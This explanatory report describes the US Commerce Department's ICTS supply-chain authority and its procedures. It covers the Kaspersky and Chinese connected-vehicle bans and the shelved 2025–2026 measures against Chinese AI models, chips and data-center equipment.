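# The US ICTS supply-chain authority and Chinese AI models and chips

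## The legal power and how Commerce uses it

The ICTS authority lets the US Department of Commerce stop people in the United States from buying or using certain foreign technology, or set conditions on it. ICTS stands for information and communications technology and services, which covers the hardware, software and services that store, process or transmit data electronically. The authority applies only to technology linked to a government or person that Commerce has listed as a "foreign adversary", a list that includes China and Russia. Commerce has used it to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky and to keep Chinese connected vehicles off the American market. Its use against Chinese AI models, and against Chinese hardware in American data centers, was still only a proposal in late November 2026.

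The ICTS authority is separate from export controls, which Commerce also runs and which are at issue in the fight over advanced chips. Export controls govern what leaves the United States or reaches foreign parties. When Commerce puts a Chinese company on its Entity List, for example, American firms need a license to supply that company with US technology. The ICTS authority governs what people in the United States may acquire, install and use. A Chinese AI laboratory on the Entity List can still offer its models to American customers, because the list restricts only what the laboratory receives.

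### From statute to rulebook

The power begins with the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). Its central provision, *Presidential authorities* in the U.S. Code, lists nine actions, from "investigate" to "prohibit", that the president may take on transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Before taking any of them, the president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad and declare a national emergency.

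President Trump did both on May 15, 2019, in the White House's *Executive Order 13873* (2019). In it, he found that foreign adversaries were exploiting weaknesses in American communications technology for espionage and other hostile purposes, and that unrestricted purchases from suppliers under their control or influence made this easier. The order gives the Secretary of Commerce the president's IEEPA powers over such purchases. Such an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents of both parties have renewed this one. The latest renewal, the White House's *Notice of May 11, 2026* (2026), extends it for one year beyond May 15, 2026.

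The order gave Commerce 150 days to publish rules. The department missed that deadline, proposing rules in November 2019 and issuing an interim rule on January 19, 2021, the last full day of Trump's first term. President Biden kept the program. In June 2021 he signed Executive Order 14034, published as the White House's *Protecting Americans' Sensitive Data From Foreign Adversaries* (2021), which builds on the 2019 emergency. It also withdrew three Trump orders against TikTok, WeChat and eight other Chinese apps, as the law-firm blog CM Trade Law reported in *Executive Order Rescinds TikTok and WeChat Prohibitions* (2021). The new order replaced bans on named apps with criteria for Commerce to use in judging "connected software applications", meaning programs that run on a user's device and exchange data over the internet. Commerce wrote these criteria into its regulations in 2023. The White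 House's *Executive Order 14117* (2024), also signed by Biden, widened the emergency to cover foreign access to Americans' bulk personal data.

Commerce finished the rule in December 2024, and it took effect on February 4, 2025. The rule is in part 791 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and Commerce explains it in *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain*, published in the Federal Register. The Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services (OICTS) applies the rule. Since March 2022, OICTS has been part of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls. OICTS is a small office, but in practice it does the investigating and drafting for a power that covers most of the digital economy. The Secretary may delegate decisions to the head of the bureau or to the executive director of OICTS.

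### The four-part test

Commerce can prohibit a transaction under the 2019 order only if it is an ICTS transaction, a foreign country or national has an interest in the property, the supplier has the required tie to a foreign adversary, and the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk. The first two conditions are easy to meet, so most of the argument in any real case will be about the supplier and the risk.

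An ICTS transaction is any acquisition, importation, transfer, installation, dealing in or use of ICTS. The definition also includes ongoing activity such as software updates, data transmission and the hosting of apps for download. During the rulemaking, some companies asked Commerce to limit "dealing in" to financial transactions, as in securities law. The department refused because some technology, such as antivirus scanning, is provided to users for free. It also defined "importation" to include electronic transmission and confirmed that the term does not cover exports. A transaction therefore does not require payment or a physical shipment, which matters for AI models that anyone can download for free.

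The requirement of a foreign property interest comes from IEEPA. Under the 2024 rule, it covers an interest of any nature, direct or indirect, including an interest in a service contract. The interest need not belong to an adversary. When one commenter objected that a trivial foreign stake could trigger a review, Commerce answered that a review would also require an adversary-linked supplier.

Under the order, a foreign adversary must own or control the technology's designer, developer, manufacturer or supplier, or that party must at least fall under the adversary's "jurisdiction or direction". As of February 2026, the listed adversaries were China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro, according to CustomsMobile's *Title 15*, a copy of the regulations on a customs-reference site. Commerce can change the list without notice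 or public comment. A company meets the definition if it has its headquarters or principal place of business in one of the listed countries, or if it is organized under that country's laws. A privately held Chinese company therefore qualifies even if it has no state shareholder and no history of misconduct. So does a company elsewhere that is controlled by people or companies that meet the definition, whether through a majority of the votes, a dominant minority, board seats or contracts. The Chinese subsidiary of an American firm may also qualify. Commerce declined to exempt such subsidiaries because Chinese law could compel them to act.

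Under the regulations, Commerce also treats technology as coming from an adversary-linked person if that person "operates, manages, maintains, repairs, updates, or services" it. The rule can therefore cover a product that an American company designed and built if a Chinese contractor maintains it.

The order describes three kinds of risk: an undue risk of sabotage or subversion of ICTS in the United States, an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy, and an "unacceptable risk" to national security or to the safety of Americans. The last is broad enough to make the others nearly redundant. The regulations do little to narrow that last category, since they define "undue or unacceptable risk" by referring back to the order. They list factors the Secretary may weigh, including the product's technical capabilities and market share, the adversary's degree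 of control over the supplier, the likelihood and severity of harm, and whether a lesser measure would address the problem. For connected apps, the list adds the sensitivity of the users and their data, and whether reliable third parties audit the software. No factor has a fixed weight or is decisive.

Commerce also limits its reviews to certain fields of technology, and the regulations name artificial intelligence as one of them. It is one of eleven "critical and emerging technologies", a list that also includes advanced computing and semiconductors. AI was already on the shorter list in the 2021 interim rule. A technology's place on the list only makes transactions involving it eligible for review. Commerce explained in 2024 that it was concerned about risky transactions involving these technologies, not the technologies in general. Part 791 does not define artificial intelligence, so it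 is unclear exactly which products the term covers, but an AI product may qualify under another heading. A chatbot app can be a connected software application, and a model running in the cloud may fall under data hosting and computing if it handles Americans' sensitive personal data.

Earlier versions of the rule covered some kinds of software and devices only if they had more than a million users or sales, and data services only if they held sensitive data on more than a million people. Commerce dropped these thresholds in 2024, reasoning that a service with few users could still be dangerous if those users had access to sensitive government information. The rule still covers only transactions on or after January 19, 2021, though a software update or repair after that date counts as a new transaction even under an older contract. It also still exempts purchases under government industrial-security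 programs and deals that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign takeovers, is examining or has already decided.

The rule's scope is very wide. Commerce estimated that it could affect between 268,000 and about 4.5 million firms and cost between $238 million and $20.3 billion a year. By giving such wide ranges, Commerce in effect admitted that the rule's reach depends on what officials choose to investigate.

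### A review from start to finish

The Secretary can open a review in response to a referral from another agency, information that a private company volunteers, or the department's own research. Commerce can demand documents and sworn answers from anyone and can issue subpoenas. Anyone who learns from the department that a transaction is under review must keep the relevant records, generally for ten years. This stage has no deadline, and an investigation can run for years before the supplier receives any formal finding.

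If officials conclude that the transaction meets the test, they send a written assessment to the heads of nine other agencies, including the secretaries of the Treasury, State and Defense and the Director of National Intelligence. The agencies have 21 days to comment, according to the regulatory text reproduced in the AI-policy archive AGORA as *ICTS Transaction Review Rule* (2024). The Commerce Secretary may treat silence as no comment and may proceed despite objections. The next step is an *initial determination*, a signed document that explains why the transaction meets the test, gives the factual basis, and proposes either a ban or conditions. The agencies get at least 21 more days' notice before the parties see it.

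Commerce then serves the document on the parties. If there are too many customers or they are too hard to identify, as with consumer software, it only has to serve the supplier. A party has 30 days to reply in writing, in up to 50 pages, and the Secretary can add up to 30 more days for good cause. The party can dispute the facts, argue that circumstances have changed, or offer *mitigation*, meaning measures that would reduce the risk enough for the transaction to continue. The party has no right to see the government's evidence, and Commerce may base the initial determination on classified information that the document cannot include. A supplier may therefore have to respond without seeing the most important part of the case against it.

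After weighing the reply, the Secretary sends a proposed final determination to the other agencies and seeks their agreement. They have 14 days to respond, and an agency that does not respond is treated as agreeing. Only an agency's deputy secretary or someone of equal or higher rank can object, which discourages casual dissent. The regulations do not specify what happens if an agency does object. If the parties never replied to the initial determination, Commerce may skip this consultation.

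Commerce must issue a *final determination* within 180 days of serving the initial one, unless the Secretary decides in writing to take longer. The final determination prohibits the transaction, allows it, or allows it on agreed conditions. If Commerce prohibits the transaction, it must publish a notice and set out how and when the activity has to stop. In 2024, Commerce removed the interim rule's reference to the "least restrictive means" of dealing with the risk, and the Secretary now orders whatever means the Secretary considers necessary. Companies had also asked for an internal appeal and a way to get advance clearance. Commerce provided neither, although the Secretary may revise or revoke a decision at any time. The Secretary may also depart from the procedure if following every step would probably cause extraordinary harm to national security.

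Violations carry IEEPA's penalties. The civil maximum per violation is the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. Willful violators face criminal fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Anyone who knowingly helps to break a ban is liable, along with the buyer and the seller.

Commerce has not applied this procedure to an individual sale, although on paper it could. Commerce said in the Federal Register that each of its reviews up to late 2024 covered all or a large part of one supplier's output, because the supplier was the source of the risk. The Kaspersky ban followed this pattern.

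### Rules for a whole category of products

Reviewing a single company works poorly when dozens of companies sell similar products, or when a banned supplier could return under a new name. For such cases Commerce can write a class-wide rule, which prohibits a category of transactions linked to a foreign adversary, whoever the supplier is. Section 2(b) of the 2019 order allows regulations that treat particular technologies or market participants as "categorically included" in the prohibition. Commerce wrote a class-wide rule for connected vehicles.

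In a review, Commerce must make its case against a particular supplier, which gets an initial determination and a chance to negotiate. With a class-wide rule, Commerce finds a risk once for the whole category, and each company must work out whether the definitions cover its products and suppliers. The rule also applies to companies founded later. Its weakness is that suppliers will design around definitions that are too narrow, while definitions that are too broad will cover harmless products that American firms depend on.

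The regulations use the phrase "class of ICTS Transactions" for both methods, so an order that bars everything one company sells also deals with a "class", although only a class-wide rule applies across suppliers.

### Limits in the statute and the courts

Commerce's power under the 2019 order is subject to the same exceptions as the president's power under IEEPA. The most important exception for software covers "informational materials", which Congress added in 1988 and broadened in 1994. It bars the president from regulating or prohibiting, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information in any format or medium. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, compact disks and news feeds. A neighboring exception protects personal communications that involve no transfer of anything of value. Commerce declined some commenters' request to write an exclusion for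 public-domain information into its own rule, but a regulation cannot narrow a statutory exception.

Courts relied on these exceptions to block the TikTok restrictions in 2020. That August, Trump had issued orders against TikTok and WeChat under IEEPA, relying on the emergency declared in 2019. Commerce then listed the prohibited transactions, such as offering the apps in app stores and hosting their data. In *TikTok v. Trump*, Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the app-store ban in September and the remaining restrictions in December. In *Marland v. Trump*, a suit by three TikTok creators, Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Philadelphia reached a similar result in October. The government argued that it was regulating business services, not the videos. Both judges answered that cutting off the services would at least indirectly regulate the exchange of informational materials, which the statute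 forbids. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler in San Francisco blocked the WeChat restrictions on a different ground. She found that they raised serious First Amendment questions, since many Chinese-speaking Americans had no real substitute for the app.

All of these were preliminary rulings by trial courts, and no appeals court had decided the merits when Biden withdrew the orders, so the rulings may persuade other judges but do not bind them. They also concerned apps whose main purpose was to carry people's speech. An antivirus program or a car's communications unit is much harder to describe as informational material. AI models fall somewhere in between, and no court has yet decided whether they qualify. The exceptions limit only what a president can do under IEEPA, not what Congress can do by statute, and the Supreme Court upheld the law Congress passed against TikTok in 2024.

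On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, a ruling that at first seemed as though it might weaken the whole ICTS program. The government had relied on IEEPA's power to "regulate" importation. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a tariff is a tax, that Congress grants taxing power expressly when it means to, and that none of IEEPA's nine verbs refers to raising revenue.

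The ruling leaves the power to prohibit transactions intact. "Prohibit" is one of the nine verbs, and the majority gave "blocking imports" and "prohibiting transactions" as examples of what the list allows. Justice Gorsuch noted in his concurrence that IEEPA lets a president impose restrictions more severe than tariffs. A ban under the 2019 order uses a power the statute explicitly grants, unlike the tariffs, which depended on a strained reading of a vague word.

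The ruling leaves a future challenger two arguments. The majority expressly declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports, so an unusual condition, such as a fee that a Chinese supplier must pay to stay on the market, could be challenged as a disguised tax. Roberts also wrote, in a part of the opinion that only two other justices joined, that courts should demand clear authorization from Congress before accepting a claim of vast economic power, even in an emergency. A company facing a very large ban would surely quote that passage, but it would still have to explain why the word "prohibit" is unclear. An opponent of a software ban would have a much stronger argument under the informational-materials exception.

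## Two completed bans: Kaspersky software and Chinese connected vehicles

Commerce has used the ICTS authority to impose two bans. In June 2024, after a review of the Russian company Kaspersky alone, it barred the company from providing antivirus and other security software in the United States. In January 2025, it issued a class-wide rule against Chinese and Russian technology in connected vehicles, which are road vehicles that exchange data wirelessly with outside networks or devices.

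### Kaspersky

The Department of Homeland Security banned Kaspersky's products from federal networks in 2017, according to Sidley's *U.S. Commerce Department Issues First-of-Its-Kind Determination Banning Certain Software Products and Services*, but companies and households could still buy them. On August 25, 2021, the Justice Department asked Commerce to review Kaspersky's American business. Commerce subpoenaed the company in May 2022, met with it twice that year and served an initial determination on October 5, 2023. Kaspersky replied in January 2024 with objections and proposed safeguards. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo signed the ban on June 14, 2024, and the department set out its reasons in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024). The case took almost three years, including more than eight months between the initial and final determinations. The current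 rules set a default of 180 days for that stage.

The link to Russia was easy to show. Kaspersky sold its software in the United States through a Massachusetts corporation, but a Russian affiliate held the rights to it, and much of the design work took place in Russia. Eugene Kaspersky, the founder, majority owner and chief executive, lived there. Russian law requires companies under its jurisdiction to assist the Federal Security Service (FSB), the domestic intelligence agency. Kaspersky did not dispute that it was under Russian jurisdiction or that it had to comply with FSB requests.

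Antivirus software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can reach every file and program on a machine, and it receives constant updates from its maker. Commerce reasoned that Russia could use this access to steal data or plant malicious code through an update, and that it could have Kaspersky withhold updates from chosen customers, leaving them exposed to new attacks. The department was particularly concerned about the Kaspersky Security Network, a feature that sends suspicious files from users' machines to the company for analysis. Kaspersky decides what counts as suspicious and can change the criteria daily, so it could in principle set them to search for sensitive documents. Some other companies built Kaspersky's code into their own products, whose users might not know it was there.

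In the published decision, Commerce does not identify any occasion on which Kaspersky did these things. It also did not argue that the software was bad at catching viruses. The department considered only whether Russia could use the products to harm the United States, and based its answer on the company's legal position and technical access. Commerce withheld the appendix containing its more detailed reply to Kaspersky because the appendix includes confidential business information, so outsiders cannot fully judge how well the department answered the company's defense.

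Kaspersky offered to change the staffing and operations of its American business and to add technical safeguards. Commerce rejected the staffing changes because employees in Russia would still have had access to the systems behind the software. It gave little weight to the company's data-protection policies because Kaspersky's leaders could rewrite them at will and its engineers could get around them by building flaws into the code. The safeguards against malicious updates did not address the risk that Kaspersky would withhold updates. Commerce found that none of the measures for protecting users' data would be "completely effective". This demanding standard leaves a supplier in an adversary country with little to offer short of cutting its ties to that country.

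The ban took effect in two steps. From July 20, 2024, Kaspersky could not make new agreements with American customers for the banned products. From September 29, it could not send updates or run the Kaspersky Security Network in the United States, and other companies could not resell its security software or build it into their products. Existing customers had about 100 days from the announcement to find a replacement. The prohibitions apply to Kaspersky and to companies that resell or integrate its products, and Commerce did not order customers to remove the software. But antivirus software without updates soon stops recognizing new threats, so the ban on updates had much the same effect as a ban on use.

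Commerce exempted training, threat reports and consulting that are "purely informational or educational in nature". This exemption fits IEEPA's exception for informational materials, although Commerce did not cite that exception. Kaspersky announced that it would gradually close its American operations from July 20, LexBlog reported. Commerce also put three Kaspersky entities on the Entity List, according to WTTL's *Commerce Adds Kaspersky to Blacklist*.

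### How the vehicle rule took shape

On March 1, 2024, Commerce published a preliminary notice with 35 questions about six vehicle systems, including battery management and driver assistance. Most of the 57 responses urged it to narrow its scope. The proposed rule, published in the Federal Register on September 26, covered only the systems that connect a car to the outside world and those that drive it without a human. Commerce dropped battery management, for example, because batteries usually communicate through the car's connectivity system anyway. After receiving 101 more comments, Commerce published the final rule in the Federal Register on January 16, 2025, four days before President Biden left office. The rule took effect on March 17, and the Trump administration has kept it.

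Commerce's two main concerns were that China or Russia could collect data on drivers and infrastructure, and that either could take control of cars remotely and disable them in traffic. As in the Kaspersky case, the department pointed to the access the technology provides and to laws that compel companies to cooperate with their governments. It also cited malware that China had already placed in American infrastructure networks. One commenter called the threats hypothetical. Commerce conceded that many of them were "forward-looking" but said it wanted to act before either country could exploit them.

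### What the rule prohibits

A *vehicle connectivity system* is hardware or software in a car that directly enables radio communication above 450 megahertz, a range that includes cellular, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. The hardware ban covers programmable parts such as modems, microcontrollers and telematics units, which link a car's internal network to the outside. It excludes brackets, simple electronics and parts used only for sensing, unlocking the car or receiving one-way signals such as GPS.

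An *automated driving system* can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis, which excludes ordinary driver assistance, such as help with steering or braking. The rule covers the software of these systems but not their sensors and computers. For both connectivity and automated driving, *covered software* means the applications, operating systems and middleware (the layer between them) that run on the system's main processor. Commerce exempted firmware, the code that directly controls a hardware component. It acknowledged that firmware poses similar risks but reasoned that banning it would amount to banning the hardware it comes with.

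Importers may not knowingly bring in connectivity hardware from a supplier linked to China or Russia, and carmakers may not knowingly import or sell vehicles containing covered software from such a supplier. A single Chinese component makes an entire automated-driving package count as Chinese. Commerce uses the same broad test for a link as elsewhere in the ICTS program. In one of its examples, three Chinese citizens on a board of eight give China control of a company because major decisions require a 75 percent majority, which the three can block. The citizenship of individual engineers alone does not establish a link.

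Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control also may not sell connected vehicles with any connectivity hardware or covered software, even if they build the cars in the United States and buy every part from American firms. Commerce reasoned that a carmaker has access to all of a vehicle's systems before the sale. These companies may not offer robotaxi services in the United States either.

The software ban and the ban on sales by Chinese- and Russian-controlled carmakers apply from model year 2027. The hardware ban applies from model year 2030, or from January 1, 2029, for parts not tied to a model year. Importers may still bring in parts to repair older cars. The rule excludes vehicles over 10,000 pounds because Commerce planned a separate rule for trucks and buses, which it later shelved.

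### What carmakers must know and certify

Companies that import connectivity hardware must file a *declaration of conformity* each year, certifying that the supplier has no prohibited link to China or Russia. Carmakers must do the same for covered software in which any foreign person has an interest. That person may be German or Japanese, so even a carmaker with no Chinese suppliers may have to file. Commerce refused to exempt allied countries because a company there may have a Chinese owner or buy from a Chinese subcontractor. It did exempt cases where the only foreign interest is a shareholding without control.

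The bans apply to companies that act "knowingly", which under the rule includes being aware of a high probability that a part comes from a prohibited supplier. A company therefore cannot protect itself by avoiding the facts. Commerce found that carmakers usually know their direct suppliers well but know much less about their suppliers' suppliers, especially for software. They now have to trace every component that directly enables connectivity. For example, if a company in a third country assembles a telematics unit around a Chinese microcontroller, an American firm that knows this is barred from importing the unit. Carmakers may rely on suppliers' written statements if they document their own checks and can produce the evidence on request.

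A company that wants to do something the rule prohibits needs an authorization. A *general authorization* covers anyone who meets its conditions, without an application. The proposed rule listed several, including one for manufacturers of fewer than 1,000 vehicles. Commerce removed them from the final rule and said it would issue them separately, which makes them easier to change.

A *specific authorization* is a license for one applicant. The company must show that its transaction does not pose an undue or unacceptable risk, and it may not go ahead while it waits for a decision. Commerce can require outside audits, cybersecurity standards or changes in corporate governance. Covington's *Commerce Department Publishes Final Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chain* (2025) notes that the department plans to use criteria "specifically constructed for each applicant". This flexibility helps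 companies with unusual problems but makes decisions hard to predict. Unlike the general ICTS rules, the connected-vehicle rule lets a company appeal a refusal to the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, or ask in advance whether the rule covers a planned transaction.

### Open-source software and older code

The rule exempts open-source software, even if Chinese programmers contributed to it, if its "human-readable source code is available in its entirety" for anyone to use, study, change and redistribute. Commerce said it was poorly placed to judge individual contributors and would rely on the openness of the code to reveal tampering. The exemption ends if a company modifies the code for its own products and keeps the changes private.

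Commerce added the words "in its entirety" with AI in mind. It explained that large language models and other neural networks do not qualify if their developers withhold source code or training data, even if the developers call them open source. Most open-weight models would fail this test, because their developers publish the trained parameters but not all the training data. The distinction makes sense given the reason for the exemption, since programmers can check source code for hidden functions but cannot read a model's behavior directly from its parameters. Commerce made a similar point about automated driving, where no single line of code determines how the car will react.

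The rule also exempts software components written before March 17, 2026, as long as no company linked to a foreign adversary maintains or changes them after that date. A carmaker can keep old code written in China if it takes over the maintenance. Commerce refused to exempt older hardware designs because the parts can stay on the road for decades and their flaws are harder to find and repair. If an AI rule had a similar exemption for older software, an American company could keep running a Chinese model released before the cutoff but could not adopt later versions.

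The department also had to explain why IEEPA's exception for informational materials does not protect car software. It reads the exception as covering only "expressive material", and car software handles functional data such as location and diagnostics. The TikTok rulings concerned videos, so they do not settle whether this reading is correct.

### Industry's objections

Suppliers argued that global teams write automotive software together, making Chinese work hard to separate out. Their trade association, Mema, asked whether the restrictions would apply to "a single line of code", according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026). Commerce refused to set a minimum amount of Chinese code. It replied that companies could add harmless code to push the Chinese share below any threshold, and that nobody had a workable way to measure that share.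 It offered the exemption for older code as partial relief.

Companies also asked for a fixed ownership threshold, such as 25 or 50 percent, to decide which suppliers count as Chinese. Commerce answered that a supplier could sell enough shares to fall below the threshold while leaving the same people in charge. This concern is reasonable, but without a fixed threshold, a carmaker may have to investigate a supplier's board, contracts and veto rights before it can certify a part.

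Commerce dropped its proposal that companies submit a full inventory of hardware and software components with each declaration. Companies had objected to the burden and to the exposure of trade secrets, so the department let them keep the supporting records themselves. Some commenters wanted the rule to cover lidar, the laser sensors that many automated cars use, and Commerce agreed that Chinese lidar could be a security risk. But it left out automated-driving hardware because the economic disruption would have been out of proportion to the reduction in risk. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main carmakers' association, supported the final rule, writing in its undated *Statement on Commerce Connected Vehicles Final Rule* that the rule "strikes a good balance" on the time needed to change supply chains.

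### Compliance in 2026

A model year usually begins before the calendar year of the same number, so carmakers were already dealing with the software ban in 2026. Ford sought permission to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus, which it builds in China. Ford develops the car's software in the United States, as AsiaOne reported in June, but installs it in China. The installation requires approval because Commerce treats a Chinese plant that installs software as one of the software's suppliers. Ford expected to begin importing the 2027 model in January 2027. On December 1, 2026, *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* (Bea, 2026) still described Ford as having requested authorization.

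Volvo Cars said in May that it had received an authorization, which it needed because its majority owner is the Chinese company Geely. It must still meet the rule's technical requirements. Commerce does not publish applications or decisions, so the public cannot tell how many carmakers have applied, what conditions Volvo accepted or whether the department treats similar companies alike.

Companies have also begun to move production and change suppliers. General Motors told some suppliers to remove Chinese parts from their supply chains by 2027 and plans to move production of the Buick Envision from China to Kansas in 2028. The Italian tiremaker Pirelli warned that one of its products could be banned because of its large Chinese shareholder, and Italy's government responded by limiting how many directors that shareholder could appoint. Members of Congress have proposed going further. *US connected-car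 crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties* (Yu, 2026) describes legislation with ownership thresholds that could affect carmakers based outside China.

### The two methods compared

The Kaspersky case required evidence about one company's owners, its software and the safeguards it offered. For vehicles, Commerce relied on general findings about Chinese and Russian law and about how cars work. Commerce did not publish proof in either case that the products had already harmed Americans. The main practical difference is that Kaspersky could argue its case before the ban, while a Chinese carmaker has to seek an exception afterward.

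Commerce took almost three years to decide on the company-specific ban of Kaspersky software, which was fully in force about three months later. It wrote the vehicle rule in less than a year, but the hardware ban will take effect about five years after the first notice. Each is a single example, and much of the delay for vehicles is due to the time carmakers need to redesign their products. Software without a physical supply chain might need a shorter transition.

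The Kaspersky ban covers the company's affiliates and successors, and products that contain its code under another brand. Other Russian antivirus companies with similar software can still sell in the United States until Commerce reviews them in a new case. Commerce rejected this company-by-company approach for vehicles because Chinese suppliers could reorganize and enter the supply chain before it could act against each of them. The vehicle rule has two weak points. Suppliers might exploit its exemptions by moving functions into firmware, and it relies on carmakers to find out who really controls their suppliers.

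## Chinese chips and equipment in American data centers

Commerce also prepared restrictions on the sale of Chinese equipment for American data centers, but the Trump administration paused them in the months before a summit with China. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has since banned imports of new Chinese power inverters and begun drafting a ban on a networking component. It is using a separate legal power, so the ICTS authority remains unused in this area.

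### The hardware and the feared harms

An AI data center is built around accelerators, the chips that do the calculations for training and running models. Nvidia makes the best-known ones, and Huawei's Ascend line is the main Chinese alternative. The accelerators sit in servers, which need networking, power and cooling equipment. Officials worry that a Chinese supplier could use this hardware to steal data or shut down a facility. They also worry that American operators will come to depend on parts that China can withhold.

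An accelerator handles a model's parameters and its users' data, and it runs on low-level software that the manufacturer updates. A hidden function could leak data or corrupt results, although stolen data would still have to get past the operator's network controls. No one has published evidence of such a function in Ascend chips. Servers also have a small management controller that lets administrators restart a machine or reinstall its software remotely, which would be useful to a saboteur. Bloomberg made the best-known public allegation of server tampering in 2018, when it reported that Chinese agents had planted tiny chips on motherboards sold by the American company Supermicro. The allegation is still unproven. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips.

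In networking, the main concern is optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals into light to send data between machines over fiber. Officials fear that Chinese firms could use them to steal data, install malware or disrupt operations. Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies said that transceivers "definitely pose a risk", according to Tom's Hardware's *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech*. Operators can encrypt the data that passes through a transceiver, so disruption seems a more realistic danger than theft. There is much stronger evidence of dependence on Chinese suppliers than of these security risks. *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Chinese companies make about two thirds of the world's supply.

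Power inverters convert the direct current from solar panels and batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. Many connect to the internet for monitoring and updates, and someone who used those connections to switch off large numbers of inverters at once might destabilize the grid that a data center relies on. Reuters reported in May 2025 that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. This is the most concrete public evidence for any of this equipment, but it does not show who put the devices there or why. Remote control of cooling systems would raise a similar concern, because servers soon overheat without them, but it has received far less public attention.

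Liz Cannon, who ran OICTS until early 2026, argued that ordinary cybersecurity rules do not solve the problem. In The Wire China's *Liz Cannon on How the U.S. Government Considers Chinese Tech*, she said that security standards can keep out hackers, but a supplier's access to its own product is "not a bug, it's a feature".

### What officials proposed in 2024 and 2025

In 2024, Commerce published a table of technologies that OICTS would examine first. *Another Misstep in U.S.-China Tech Security Policy* (Sherman, 2026) lists semiconductors, energy generation and storage, mobile network hardware and advanced cloud services among the table's high priorities. The table did not propose any bans.

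The Trump administration stated a broader aim in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025). In a section on faster permits for data centers, the plan recommends building the American "AI computing stack" on American products. It also recommends that the energy and telecommunications systems that support AI be "free from foreign adversary information and communications technology and services", including software and relevant hardware.

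The wording comes directly from the ICTS program and clearly covers Chinese transceivers and inverters. But the passage is better understood as a goal than as a draft rule. It does not name a responsible agency, set a deadline or mention the 2019 order, whereas many other recommendations in the plan name a lead department. Taken literally, the call for a stack of American products would also exclude memory chips from South Korea.

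### Chinese accelerators

Commerce has not published a proposal to ban Chinese AI accelerators under the ICTS authority. It could do so, since its rules cover semiconductors, but a ban would have little immediate effect. US sales of Huawei's Ascend chips are probably close to zero, although Commerce does not publish a count. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, and that he expected most or all to go to companies in China. American operators can buy leading chips from Nvidia and others, and they would take on serious legal risk by dealing with Huawei.

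The lack of an American market for Chinese accelerators does not rule out a ban. Cannon recalled that there were no Chinese electric passenger cars in the United States when Commerce began work on the vehicle rule, and that the department wanted to act before they arrived. Banning the accelerators early would cost little, because hardly any American company would have to replace anything.

Two export-control measures are easy to mistake for such a ban. In May 2025, Commerce warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export controls, because the company had probably designed or made them with American technology and without the required license. That warning gives American buyers a strong reason to avoid the chips.

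The other measure, which took effect on November 19, 2026, concerns American chips. Suppliers now need a license for advanced chips they know will go into a data center that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### How the restrictions came to be shelved

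Reuters reported in February 2026, in an article carried by The Standard, that the administration had shelved the planned restrictions on Chinese data-center equipment and a ban on China Telecom's American operations. It had also put on hold bans on domestic sales of TP-Link routers, on the American internet business of China Unicom and China Mobile, and on sales of Chinese electric trucks and buses. Two of Reuters' sources said all of these measures were meant to stop China from stealing sensitive data and from gaining access to connected systems that it could use to sabotage critical infrastructure.

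Kessler had already held the measures back through much of 2025, saying he needed support from the White House and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, two people told Reuters. In October 2025, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in South Korea and agreed to a trade truce. According to Transport Topics' *US Pauses Crackdown on Blacklisted Chinese Firms*, the United States suspended for one year an export-control rule on companies majority-owned by blacklisted firms. China delayed its new restrictions on rare-earth exports by 12 months. Manufacturers need these metals for magnets and many electronic parts, and China dominates the supply.

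After the truce, leaders told OICTS staff to "focus on Iran and Russia", according to two of Reuters' sources. The office had already banned Russia's Kaspersky, but neither country supplies much of the hardware in American data centers. The instruction would have stopped most work on Chinese chips and equipment in those data centers.

This account comes from anonymous sources. Commerce did not comment on the change of focus, and neither the department nor Kessler responded to the claim that he had delayed the measures. The department said it was "actively" using its authorities against foreign technology risks. But the public record of what happened to a planned drone rule supports the sources' account.

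Commerce asked for comments on Chinese and Russian drones in January 2025 and sent a proposed rule to the White House for review on October 8, about three weeks before the truce. Officials held meetings on it until December 19, including one with the Chinese manufacturer DJI, which called blanket restrictions unnecessary and harmful to American users. Commerce withdrew the proposal on January 8, 2026. David Shepardson of Reuters, citing a government official, reported that the decision appeared to be tied to preparations for Trump's meeting with Xi in Beijing. Commerce had not sent the truck and bus rule to the White House for review.

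TP-Link may have had a stronger case than the others against a ban. The California company separated from a Chinese firm in 2024 and denies being under foreign control. In 2025 it suggested ways for Commerce to address the security concerns, and two sources said these suggestions had made a milder rule possible.

### The change of leadership at OICTS

On January 23, 2026, *Trump administration pushes out official whose unit banned Chinese vehicles, sources say* (Freifeld and Shepardson, 2026) reported that Cannon had resigned under pressure as executive director of OICTS. Reuters' sources said that she would otherwise have been reassigned and that the administration wanted to replace her with a political appointee. Her successor was to be Katelyn Christ, an appointee who had worked at the office before. One source thought Christ might revive some of the measures if relations with China worsened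 after the summit.

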